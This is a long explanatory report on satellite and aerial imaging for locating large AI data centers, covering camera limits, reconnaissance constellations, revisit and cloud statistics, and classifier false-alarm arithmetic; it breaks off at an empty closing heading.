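| Hypothetical terapixel camera | Low orbit | 1,000 billion | 90,000 km² |

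No camera in orbit is publicly known to have more pixels than Gaia's, let alone a terapixel. Military satellites could secretly carry larger sensors, but they have little reason to carry a terapixel one because they can cover the same ground with far fewer pixels by scanning.

### A terapixel camera in a single frame

A terapixel camera is physically possible. *Petapixel photography and the limits of camera information capacity* (Brady, Marks and colleagues, 2013) gives the maximum number of pixels in one frame as roughly the area of the camera's opening divided by the square of the wavelength. For green light, a terapixel needs an opening at least 62 cm wide, and a petapixel needs one about 20 m wide. The "petapixel" in the paper's title refers to the information captured per second, including color and other properties of the light, not the number of pixels in one frame. The cameras that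 Brady's group wanted to push toward this limit take gigapixel frames.

Practical cameras fall well short of the limit. *Multiscale gigapixel photography*, an earlier paper from the same DARPA-funded work, describes AWARE-2, a camera that takes one-gigapixel snapshots through an opening only 16 mm wide. It names several obstacles to larger pixel counts: lens errors that grow with the size of the optics, the cost of the sensors, and the difficulty of transmitting and processing so much data.

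These obstacles are severe for a terapixel satellite. Suppose it flies at 300 km and takes images with 10 cm pixels, so that each frame shows a square 100 km on a side. With detector elements 5 micrometers wide, the focal length is:

0.000005 m × 300,000 m ÷ 0.1 m = 15 m

That is slightly shorter than WorldView-3's focal length, so it is no great difficulty. The sensor is much harder. A million detector elements in each direction, at 5 micrometers each, make a sensor 5 m on a side:

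1,000,000 × 0.000005 m = 5 m

The sensor would have an area of 25 m², about 66 times that of Gaia's. Building it would take 62,500 chips like those in the Rubin camera, which have 16 megapixels each. Under the diffraction limit, a mirror only 2 m wide is needed to resolve 10 cm detail from this height, so the sensor would be two and a half times as wide as the mirror. The telescope would also have to form a sharp image across a field of 19 degrees, compared with 3.5 degrees for the Rubin camera.

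Smaller detector elements, say 1 micrometer wide, would reduce the sensor to 1 m on a side and the focal length to 3 m. But a 2 m mirror with such a short focal length bends light very steeply, which makes it hard to keep the image sharp over a wide field.

The satellite also moves so fast at this height that the ground crosses a 10 cm pixel in 14 millionths of a second. To expose a frame for longer without blurring it, the satellite would have to turn to keep its view fixed on the ground, then turn back for the next frame.

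### Why scanning needs far fewer pixels

A strip scanner uses the same motion to build its picture. To photograph a strip 100 km wide with 10 cm pixels, it needs a million pixels in each row. Even with 100 rows to collect more light, it has 100 million pixels, a ten-thousandth as many as the terapixel frame camera. The satellite moves 100 km in about 14 seconds, and in that time the scanner records a trillion pixels, as many as the frame camera does. The frame camera's only advantage is that it records the whole square at once, which makes no difference when photographing a building.

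Existing satellites already scan very quickly. WorldView-3 circles the Earth in 97 minutes, according to the image supplier European Space Imaging, so its view moves over the ground at about 6.9 km per second. With its 13.1 km swath, it covers:

13.1 km × 6.9 km per second = about 90 km² per second

At 30 cm per pixel, WorldView-3 records about a billion pixels per second. The Rubin Observatory's camera has far more pixels in a single frame, but it takes only one image about every 40 seconds, so it averages 80 million pixels per second, about a twelfth of WorldView-3's rate.

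At 90 km² per second, scanning all 9.6 million km² of China takes about 107,000 seconds, or 30 hours, of imaging. That leaves out cloud and the overlap between neighboring strips. The imaging would also be spread over many passes, because a satellite in low orbit spends only a few minutes over China on each one.

Operators can also join several strips into a larger image. According to the WorldView-3 data sheet published by NV5 Geospatial, a mapping company, the satellite can turn back and forth during one pass to photograph five neighboring strips, together covering 66.5 by 112 km. That is almost 7,500 km², about three quarters of the area of the hypothetical terapixel frame, though with pixels at least three times as wide.

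Some satellites cover much more ground than WorldView-3. The World Meteorological Organization's catalog *Satellite* lists Jilin-1 Kuanfu 01C, a Chinese satellite launched in May 2022 with a resolution of 0.5 m and a swath of 150 km. If that resolution is the pixel size and the view moves at about 7 km per second, the satellite records some 4 billion pixels per second and could scan an area the size of China in about two and a half hours of imaging time. The Federation of American Scientists considers half-meter pixels sufficient to identify a data center's main equipment. Cameras already in orbit are therefore more than fast enough to search a whole country in useful detail.

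The same is true of commercial fleets. Vantor, formerly Maxar's satellite imaging business, operates ten imaging satellites. Six of them, the WorldView Legion series, have 34 cm pixels and a 10 km swath, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Vantor (2026) says the fleet can collect more than 3.5 million km² of roughly 30 cm images per day. That is between 30 and 39 terapixels a day, or about one terapixel every 40 minutes. The amount the satellites actually collect depends on the weather and on customers' orders.

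### Sending the images to the ground

For a satellite that scans this fast, the radio link can be a tighter limit than the camera. WorldView-3 records 11 bits per pixel, so its sharpest images, which are black-and-white, produce more than 10 gigabits per second on their own. Its data sheet lists a maximum transmission rate of 1.2 gigabits per second. Without compression, the satellite's 2,199-gigabit memory would fill after about three and a half minutes of scanning and take half an hour to empty.

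WorldView-3 also takes longer to send a day's images than to collect them. It can collect up to 680,000 km² per day in about two hours of scanning, but sending those images uncompressed would take 18 hours. Compressing the files to a quarter of their size, for example, would cut this to four and a half hours. The satellite can transmit directly only when a ground station is in view, so operators need stations in many places.

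Uncompressed black-and-white images of all of China at 30 cm would take up about 147 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. One satellite with WorldView-3's radio would need 11 days of continuous transmission to send them to the ground, or nearly three days if they were compressed to a quarter of the size. Several satellites and ground stations can split the transmission, and images of particular interest can be sent first. Vantor advertises delivery to the ground as soon as 15 minutes after its satellites take an image.

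A terapixel camera would make the problem far worse. The satellite would have to take a new frame every 14 seconds to photograph a continuous strip, but a radio like WorldView-3's would need two and a half hours to send each uncompressed frame.

The designers of ARGUS-IS faced a similar mismatch and solved it by processing the images on the aircraft. At 8 bits per pixel, the sensor produces about 216 gigabits per second, nearly 800 times as much as its 274-megabit-per-second radio link can carry. The aircraft therefore sends only parts of the picture. People on the ground can request at least 65 video windows of 640 by 480 pixels, which together show about 1% of the full picture. The aircraft's computers also find vehicle-sized moving objects anywhere in the view and send small pictures of them. They compress everything before sending it.

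A satellite could reduce its data in the same way. Its computer could delete images of cloud and open sea, or send only images of places where software recognized a likely data center. Deleting more than cloud and sea is risky, though, because analysts might later learn that a state was building data centers of an unfamiliar shape and want to search images the satellite had already deleted. Saving a few hours of transmission also gains little, since large data centers take many months to build. It is safer to send every clear image of land and search the archive on the ground.

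### What continuous watching would add

Repeated scanning gives a series of still images, while a camera that stays pointed at one area also records what happens between scans. SNC lists rewinding recorded video and studying daily routines among the uses of Gorgon Stare. An analyst can pick out a vehicle and follow it back through the video to where it came from.

Continuous video of a data center would catch even brief truck deliveries, and analysts could follow the trucks back to a warehouse or onward to a second site they did not know about. They could also count the staff cars that arrive for each shift. They could not see inside a closed truck, so they could not tell from the video whether it was delivering chips or office furniture.

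Satellites in low orbit are badly suited to continuous watching. A satellite at 300 km can view a place from within 45 degrees of vertical for only about a minute and a half, so another would have to arrive every minute or two. A geostationary satellite could watch all day, but it needs a 24 m mirror to resolve 1 m. Getting enough pixels would be easy by comparison. DARPA's MOIRE program aimed to watch an area of 10 by 10 km from geostationary orbit, which at 1 m per pixel takes only 100 megapixels, fewer than the Phase One camera has.

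Video of a larger area would also exceed the radio link's capacity. Watching all of New York City with 10 cm pixels at 12 frames per second, the rate FlightGlobal reports for Gorgon Stare, would produce about 10 terabits per second, more than 8,000 times what WorldView-3 can send. Taking one image per minute would reduce this to 14 gigabits per second, which is still twelve times WorldView-3's capacity without compression. It would also make it much harder to follow one car in traffic.

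Construction of a large data center is slow enough to follow with a clear image every week or two, so video adds almost nothing.

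## Counting the satellites and how often they can look

How often a state can get a clear picture of a construction site depends on how many satellites it has, their orbits and the weather. The United States has recently enlarged its fleet faster than any other country, but it publishes little about what the new satellites can do.

### The US proliferated architecture

For decades the NRO relied on a few large and expensive satellites, such as the KH-11s. On May 22, 2024, it launched the first 21 satellites of a constellation of small ones, which it calls its proliferated architecture. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026), the agency wants "hundreds of small satellites on orbit" so that it can look at places more often, cover more ground and keep working if some satellites fail.

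The 16th mission, NROL-132, launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on December 5, 2026. The Express Tribune's *SpaceX launches mission to expand US intelligence satellite network* (2026) reports that the Falcon 9's first stage was making its 21st flight. Dinner's *SpaceX sends classified US spy satellites to orbit in early-morning launch* (2026) reports that the previous mission, NROL-136, had launched 13 days earlier, on November 22.

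The NRO gives only round numbers for its satellites in orbit, not an exact count of the new constellation. In December 2025 the NRO (2025) said it had launched more than 200 satellites in the previous two years, "many" of them part of the proliferated architecture. After NROL-132, it said it had launched "hundreds" over several years.

Outsiders can do better, because US military satellites receive consecutive public "USA" numbers even when their orbits are secret. The first batch, for example, runs from USA 354 to USA 374. *SpaceX Starshield*, a page in an online directory of US military rockets and missiles, counts the satellites on each launch up to June 2026:

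| Period | Missions | Satellites launched |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2024 | 6 | 104 |
| 2025 | 5 | 85 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 40 |
| November and December 2026 | 2 | Not disclosed |

The total to June is 229, including two satellites on a 2024 mission that probably had a different purpose. The other missions carried 8 to 22 satellites each. If the two missions since June did too, the NRO has now launched between 245 and 273.

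The astronomer Jonathan McDowell independently arrived at the same numbers for each launch up to mid-June. His *Starshield Statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists all 218 satellites from the main batches as still in orbit, with 127 in operational orbits and 91 drifting. The United States doesn't publish the orbits, so this division is less certain than the count.

The launch pace has varied. The NRO launched more of these satellites between May and December 2024 than in all of 2025, and in 2026 it went five months without a mission. *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, as saying that the United States was putting more than 200 satellites into orbit in three months, compared with about 400 in the past decade. He must have been counting other satellites too, because the two NRO missions that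 autumn would have carried only about 44 even if each matched the largest earlier batch.

### Who builds them and what they do

The NRO has not named the builders. Reuters, citing five unnamed sources, reported that SpaceX signed a $1.8 billion contract with the agency in 2021 for hundreds of satellites (*Elon Musk’s SpaceX building spy satellite network for US intel agency*, carried by The Times of Israel). Reuters later reported that the defense company Northrop Grumman supplies sensors for some of the satellites and tests them before launch, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop Collaborating With SpaceX on Classified Intelligence Satellite Network*.

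Observers generally think the satellites in the proliferated architecture are Starshields, a government version of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, but as of June 2026 neither SpaceX nor the NRO had confirmed this. The prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 share offering lists target tracking, optical and radio reconnaissance and missile warning among Starshield's uses, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

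The agency has been more open about the satellites' purpose. Major General Chris Povak, an NRO deputy director, has said the constellation will be the basis for a system that tracks moving targets on the ground. The agency's press kit for a June 2026 launch says the constellation includes "electro-optical, radar, and relay satellites", the last of which pass data between satellites by laser. This confirms that some satellites take optical images and others take radar images, but the number of each is secret, and some, such as the relays, may take no images.

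Their resolution is not public either. Povak said that a single small satellite collects less detailed data than some of the agency's more complex ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. This makes their images easier to share with allies and suggests that their optical images are coarser than the KH-11's, although he gave no figure. Reuters' sources called the images high-resolution, a term that companies use for anything from 30 cm to a meter or more. Without the mirror width, the resolution limit can only be roughly estimated. An arbitrarily chosen 50 cm mirror, for example, has a calculated limit of 40 cm from a height of 300 km.

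The official figures for the constellation's output are hard to reconcile. On December 3, 2025, Povak said that it had made more than 160,000 collections of images and other data. Four months later, in the speech *Vigilance Without Delay*, NRO principal deputy director Adkins (2026) said it had made more than 400,000 in 2025 alone. Unless output rose sharply in the last four weeks of the year, the two men were counting different things. Even the larger figure comes to only about 1,100 collections a day, or six or seven per satellite. A collection could be one small image or a long strip, so the figure doesn't show how much ground the satellites photographed.

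### China's imaging satellites

China also has a large government fleet. In 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 510 Chinese satellites able to collect intelligence with optical, radar or radio sensors. US Space Command counted 359 as of January 2024, more than three times the number in 2018. These official US figures cover more than imaging satellites. They also include satellites that China describes as civilian or commercial, so they aren't comparable with the NRO's count of its own satellites.

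China's main military series is Yaogan, which means "remote sensing". China has launched well over a hundred since 2006 and officially says they are for land surveys, crop estimates and disaster relief, but foreign analysts regard most of them as reconnaissance satellites. Some carry cameras and others carry radar. Several groups of three appear to locate ships by their radio signals. Payload reports, using McDowell's data, that Yaogans make up about half of China's defense payloads. It also reports that China's yearly total had begun to level off by 2024, when the United States launched 122 defense payloads, nearly triple its 2023 total.

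China's Gaofen ("high resolution") program is officially civilian. The first Gaofen satellite launched in 2013, and the series includes optical and radar satellites, some with pixels that cover less than a meter of ground. Jilin-1 is a commercial fleet run by Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a state-backed company in the northeastern city of Changchun. The fleet has more than 100 satellites in orbit, including the Kuanfu satellites, which image wide strips of ground. The company advertises more than 30 visits a day to any place on Earth.

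China also watches from geostationary orbit. Gaofen-4, launched in 2015, has pixels of 50 m in visible light, too coarse to show more than the outline of a very large campus. Yaogan-41 followed in December 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated from the progress of earlier satellites that it might show detail of about 2.5 m. That looks optimistic, because by the diffraction formula, resolving 2.5 m from this height requires a mirror almost 10 m wide, and the nose cone of the rocket that launched Yaogan-41 is only about 5 m across. The estimate could still be right if it refers to pixel size or if the mirror unfolds in space. A rigid 4 m mirror would resolve about 6 m, which is enough to follow the construction of a data hall.

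Yaogan-41 can't see the United States, though, because it stays above the Indian and Pacific Ocean region, where the Earth's curve hides most of the Americas from it. To monitor American data centers, China has to use its satellites in lower orbits.

### Other governments

Most other states with reconnaissance satellites have only a few. The table lists the main government systems launched by the end of 2025.

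| State | Main imaging satellites | Finest detail | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Persona and Bars-M (optical), Kondor-FKA (radar) | About 1 m for Kondor-FKA | Official |
| France | Three CSO (optical) | About 20 cm | Estimated |
| Germany | SARah (radar) | Secret | None |
| Italy | COSMO-SkyMed (radar) | Secret for military images | None |
| India | Cartosat (optical), RISAT (radar) | About 25 cm pixels | Official |
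| Japan | Information Gathering Satellites (optical and radar) | About 30 cm | Estimated |
| Israel | Ofek (optical and radar) | Under 50 cm | Official |
| South Korea | One optical, four radar | About 30 cm | Estimated |

A small fleet can still watch a few known places closely. South Korea built its five satellites to monitor North Korea, and its military expects them to pass over about every two hours. Four carry radar, so they can work at night. Their orbits turn back not far north of the Korean peninsula instead of running over the poles, and their tracks crowd together near the turn. The same fleet would be much less useful for searching a country the size of China.

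Russia's satellite reconnaissance is weaker than its history suggests. The two Persona satellites it launched in 2013 and 2015 are past their planned lifetimes and may no longer work. European states share some of their images. France supplies mainly optical images, while Germany and Italy supply mainly radar.

### Commercial fleets

A state without its own satellites can buy images, subject to the restrictions governments place on sellers. The figures in this table come from the operators and are pixel sizes for the optical fleets and resolutions for ICEYE.

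| Operator | Type | Finest detail | Advertised revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor (US) | Optical | About 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day |
| Airbus, Pléiades Neo (Europe) | Optical | 30 cm | About once a day |
| BlackSky (US) | Optical | 35 cm | Up to once an hour |
| Chang Guang, Jilin-1 (China) | Optical | About 50 cm | More than 30 times a day |
| Planet, Dove satellites (US) | Optical | 3 to 4 m | About once a day |
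| ICEYE (Finland) | Radar | 25 cm or finer | Several times a day |

Planet's Doves look straight down and photograph nearly all land every day, while the other operators mostly photograph what customers order. The Doves' images are too coarse to identify cooling equipment, but the main Colossus building would fill more than 4,000 of their pixels. If an analyst learns of a suspicious building in 2026, Planet's archive will probably show when its construction began.

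The highest revisit figures may overstate how often satellites can photograph a given site, because operators usually quote them for the most favorable latitudes and count steeply slanted views. The figures also ignore cloud, and a satellite passing over the site may be photographing something else for another customer.

### Working out a revisit time

Revisit time follows from a fairly simple calculation. Suppose that WorldView-3 has to photograph a site near Beijing, at 40 degrees north. It circles the Earth every 97 minutes, or about 14.8 times a day, while the planet turns beneath it. Successive tracks therefore cross the equator some distance apart:

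40,075 km ÷ 14.8 = about 2,700 km

Tracks get closer together toward the poles. At 40 degrees north, the spacing shrinks by the cosine of the latitude:

2,700 km × 0.77 = about 2,070 km

From 617 km up, a satellite that tilts its view by up to 20 degrees can reach about 225 km to either side of its track, a band 450 km wide. The site falls inside that band on only some days. On average, the time between daytime opportunities is:

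2,070 km ÷ 450 km = 4.6 days

This nearly matches the 4.5 days that the disaster relief charter lists for WorldView-3 at the same tilt.

A more slanted view shortens the wait between photographs. At 45 degrees, the band is about 1,300 km wide and the satellite can photograph the site every 1.6 days. The image is worse because the site is farther away and the camera sees the ground at an angle. A pixel that covers 31 by 31 cm directly below the satellite covers about 46 by 73 cm at this tilt.

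Adding satellites also shortens the wait, roughly in proportion. Ten satellites like WorldView-3 would have about six daytime opportunities a day within 45 degrees. In the usual Sun-synchronous orbit, most would arrive at about the same time of morning. Vantor put some of its newer satellites into orbits that turn back at middle latitudes, which brings them over cities such as Beijing more often and at different hours. This helps explain how Vantor can advertise 15 visits with a fleet of ten.

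The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the NRO's constellation could do. If 100 of its satellites carried optical cameras, flew as high as WorldView-3 and could tilt by 45 degrees, they would have about 63 opportunities a day to photograph a site at 40 degrees north in daylight, or one every 11 or 12 minutes. At half that height, each satellite would reach less ground, and the interval would grow to about 22 minutes. This fleet is hypothetical, but the figures show that following one building takes far fewer than hundreds of satellites.

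Pointing helps only when the operator knows where to look. To photograph everything, a satellite has to lay its swaths side by side, so its coverage is limited by the width of the swath. WorldView-3, with a swath of 13.1 km, would take 158 days to fill the gap between two tracks at Beijing's latitude, even with perfect weather. A satellite with a 150 km swath in a similar orbit would take about two weeks. A fleet can therefore revisit a known site within hours and still need weeks or months to photograph a whole country.

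### What cloud and darkness take away

An optical satellite loses about half its passes to darkness, since a satellite that crosses Beijing in the morning crosses it again at night. The calculation above already leaves out the night passes. Farther north, the loss depends on the season. North of the Arctic Circle, the Sun stays below the horizon for part of the winter, and an optical fleet of any size can get no ordinary daylight images there then.

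Clouds are a bigger obstacle in most places. Michael King and colleagues (2013) used twelve years of data from a NASA satellite and found that clouds cover about 55% of the world's land on average. Some regions are much cloudier. Chongqing, in southwestern China, is in an area the Chinese government has chosen as a national computing hub. It gets just over 1,000 hours of sunshine a year, about a quarter of its daylight hours, and in midwinter the share falls below a tenth.

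Sunshine is not a perfect measure of what a satellite can see, because a small site may be visible through a gap in the clouds. As an approximation, though, it gives the chance that any one pass produces a clear image. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of passes, then:

chance of at least one clear image = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

WorldView-3 alone gets about six good daytime passes in 30 days. The table compares this with a fleet that passes once a day.

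| Conditions | Chance that one pass is clear | Clear image within 30 days, 6 passes | Clear image within 30 days, 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average land | 45% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Chongqing, whole year | 25% | 82% | Over 99% |
| Chongqing, midwinter | 8% | 39% | 92% |

These chances are somewhat too high, because the formula treats each pass as independent and cloud often lasts for days. Persistent cloud also limits the value of very large optical fleets. If Chongqing is overcast from dawn to dusk, even sixty satellites can't photograph the ground there that day.

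Radar works through cloud and in darkness, so a radar satellite that could reach as wide a band as WorldView-3 could take an image of Chongqing every 2.3 days throughout the year. WorldView-3 would wait about 18 days on average for a clear view, and nearly two months in midwinter. Radar images show steel frames, new walls and rows of metal equipment well, and an analyst can compare two images taken from the same angle to find what has changed. They are less useful for identifying a piece of equipment. Radar can record construction through a cloudy winter, and an optical image on the first clear day can then show what the builders have installed.

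### Sharper images or more frequent ones

For construction that takes many months, more frequent images matter more than sharper ones, at least up to about one clear image a week. Commercial satellites already show enough detail to identify the main equipment, but clouds may keep a single satellite from getting a clear image of a site like Chongqing for a whole winter. Clouds would block a sharper camera too, but a few more satellites would help, especially if some carried radar.

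Once images arrive weekly, more frequent ones add little. Monthly images could miss short stages of construction, such as the weeks when cranes lift cooling units into place, which weekly images would probably show.

Sharper images are still useful for the occasional close look, and the NRO has kept its large satellites. Povak says the agency needs both large and small ones. Each site needs a close look only once or twice during construction, which the existing satellites can provide.

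The larger benefit of a big fleet is that it can watch many places at once. If the NRO used one in a hundred of the 400,000 collections that Adkins reported for 2025, it could make one collection a week at each of about 77 sites, provided it already knew where they were.

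## Searching a country for unknown data centers

Analysts would search for unknown data centers in four steps. They would first use power lines, permits and news reports to decide where to look, then scan cheap, low-resolution images of those areas for new construction. Software would pick out the sites that look most like data centers, and the analysts would order high-resolution images of those sites. Researchers have published work on each step, but mostly using sites whose locations they already knew.

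Starting with coarse images saves a lot of money. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even at the lowest price, one set of sharp images of all of China would cost about $144 million, and analysts would need new ones regularly. Sentinel-2's images are free and cover the same ground every five days. At their 10 m resolution, China takes up about 96 billion pixels, roughly a thousandth as many as at 30 cm, so software can process them much faster. A state with its own satellites doesn't pay commercial prices, but it also needs its sharpest cameras for other work.

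### Choosing where to look

A large data center almost always connects to the grid eventually, so Epoch AI expects to find a substation nearby. Maps of high-voltage lines therefore help rule out a lot of empty land. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, demonstrated a simple version of this method in its webinar *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026). The presenter's script downloads Sentinel-2 images of a chosen square, 6 km on a side in the example, from two periods. The user can then overlay maps of transmission lines and land cover. Each run takes three to five minutes, so covering China's 267,000 such squares would take one computer about two years, or a few hundred computers a few days. However, the presenter started from projects that were already public, such as an Amazon data center in North Carolina whose outline had appeared in a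 trade magazine.

Developers also tend to choose similar places. *Where Can Hyperscale Data Centers Still Be Built in the United States?* describes two statistical methods that use the surroundings of existing large data centers to identify suitable land. Both identified a limited amount. A map made this way is useful for deciding where to look first, but it would rank a site low if the builders chose an unusual location, for instance because they had their own gas supply.

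Documents can help analysts narrow the search to a town or address. US developers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and many local governments publish the applications online, sometimes with blueprints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests also using news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply specialized parts for data centers. Analysts can use public directories to cross off known sites, although some directories are more complete than others. In a secretive state, most of these documents may be unavailable, so analysts have to rely more on images.

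### Scanning for new construction

Builders clear the land before they start, and bare ground stands out in coarse images. Software can detect it by measuring vegetation. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts compare the two in an index called NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

The vegetation index is high over crops and forest and close to zero over bare soil or concrete. Milan Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* applies it to Sentinel-2 images, controlling for the season so that harvests and winters aren't mistaken for construction. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break in the index when construction began. At fourteen of them the loss was substantial, with a median drop of 0.35, and didn't extend beyond the edge of the site.

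Free images can show when construction began at a known data center. Finding an unknown one is harder because housing estates, warehouses and solar farms also replace vegetation. The vegetation index is of little use in deserts, which have hardly any vegetation to lose. At the 100 MW Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists looked for roads and disturbed ground instead.

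Ajman also shows how long a building site can remain ambiguous. In May 2024, images showed only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, and the developer had not yet announced the location. Eighteen months later, in November 2025, builders were still working on the roof. Builders usually put up the roof and walls before they install the telltale cooling units and substations. Software that flags cleared land therefore has to keep a list of building sites and recheck each one, perhaps for more than a year.

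People can search a small area by eye. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, but the researchers recognized the buildings there from an Amazon site in Indiana. Madison County covers about 1,900 km². China is about 5,000 times larger, and an outsider may not know its builders' standard designs.

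Small data centers are hard even to notice in coarse images. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW facility fits in a building of roughly 2,000 m², which would cover only 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. In Planet's daily images it would cover 125 to 220 pixels, enough to show the building's shape but not its cooling equipment.

### Clymer's classifier

Software would have to do most of the recognition in a search of a whole country. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a program in 2025 that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in its sample with a capacity above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

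Their account of the program leaves out how it works, what images Clymer trained it on, how many large sites he tested and how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. The number of large sites matters a great deal. If a classifier misses a share *m* of all large data centers, its chance of finding all *n* sites in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of *m* as implausible if it makes the observed result less than 5% likely. That gives:

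highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Large sites in the test, all found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A classifier that misses a quarter of all large data centers could thus get a perfect score on ten sites. The four misses are even weaker evidence, because by the same calculation, a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time.

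The results also don't locate the threshold precisely. The largest site that the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the results would be the same whether the program starts to fail at 4 MW or 9 MW. Ten megawatts is a convenient round number for the threshold.

Any such test also has to use known data centers, which are likely to be easier to recognize than undiscovered ones, and many of which are in the United States. Epoch AI notes that substations in countries such as China are often inside rectangular buildings, with only the cables visible. A classifier trained on American sites might rely on seeing an open yard of transformers and miss these data centers.

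Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, and that more effort or secret methods might find smaller sites. Their argument is reasonable, but the parties to an agreement would need to know how many large sites a search misses, and one study with an unreported sample size can't establish that.

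### Why small sites are hard to recognize

A better reason to expect a threshold near 10 MW is that cooling equipment is a data center's most distinctive feature from above, and smaller facilities use the same equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centers of three sizes.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 MW of heat. It typically uses an array of tall cooling towers on the ground or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which is economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000 m² building is unusual. A single tower is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because there are so many smaller buildings. A 2018 US government survey counted about 5.9 million commercial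 buildings, nearly all in the smaller group, which means roughly 175,000 smaller buildings have a tower.

Manufacturers' standard designs for data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, use air-cooled chillers rather than cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same boxes. Central chillers serve 19% of all US commercial floor space.

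A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12 m shipping container and produces about 100 kW of heat. Its outdoor cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners that about 43% of US commercial buildings have, so nothing on the outside distinguishes the container.

The type of cooling is not always a reliable guide, because some very large sites also use air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI identified rows of them at Stargate Abilene, each with 24 fans. The number of units may be a better clue. If one chiller can remove about 1 MW of heat, a 1 MW facility needs only one or two, as a hospital might, while a 10 MW facility needs at least ten, which would look odd around a building 45 m square.

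Koopmanschap and Barten also rate other ways of finding a facility whose owner is not trying to hide it:

| H100-equivalents | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records | Documents and informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Work | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | Work | Work | Partly work | Work |
| 1,000 | Fail | Partly work | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partly work |

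Aircraft are slightly better than satellites at finding data centers of 1,000 H100-equivalents because they can photograph equipment from the side and in finer detail. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Flying over a site and reading its electricity records usually require permission from the state being searched, so a state acting alone would depend mainly on satellites and informants.

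The ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The cooling equipment seems to support the rating for satellites at 10,000 H100-equivalents well, but that rating assumes someone examines the right building in a sharp enough image.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose that software examines a million large buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones:

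1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 false alarms

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study the computing industry, estimated in 2023 with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten say this is probably an undercount because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Even if the software found every data center in the estimate, only about 3 to 12% of the buildings it flagged would be data centers.

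A search for AI chips will also turn up many data centers that do other work, such as storing files or running websites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to computing other than AI, though the share has probably changed since then.

The 1% error rate and the million buildings are both assumptions. Clymer's actual error rate could be much lower or higher. The world probably has more than a million buildings of at least 2,000 m², and false alarms increase in proportion to the number of buildings. In this example, a classifier would need an error rate of roughly 0.03 to 0.13% to flag no more ordinary buildings than data centers.

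A false alarm at this stage only requires an analyst to look at another picture. If each of the 10,000 sites takes ten minutes, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. The images would cost more than the analyst's time. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so 10,000 images would cost $3 million at $300 each and $30 million at $3,000 each. That would be a small expense for a government, though a large one for a research group.

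Sharp images would clear many of the candidates quickly. A large building with loading bays and trucks along its sides but no cooling equipment is probably a warehouse. If analysts wrongly kept 1% of the 10,000 ordinary buildings, only 100 would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because buildings that software mistakes for data centers often look like data centers to people too. A refrigerated warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine has cooling equipment, so another picture would not rule it out. To settle these cases, analysts would need different evidence, such as the owner's name, electricity records or a visit.

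Analysts could also shorten the list by searching only for recent construction, since most large AI data centers are new. If a tenth of the million buildings were new, the 1% error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. But builders can convert old buildings. xAI put Colossus in a former appliance factory, so a search limited to new buildings would have missed one of the world's largest AI data centers. The substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment that xAI added outside would have been visible, so it makes sense to look for new equipment as well as new buildings.

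### How much Epoch AI has found

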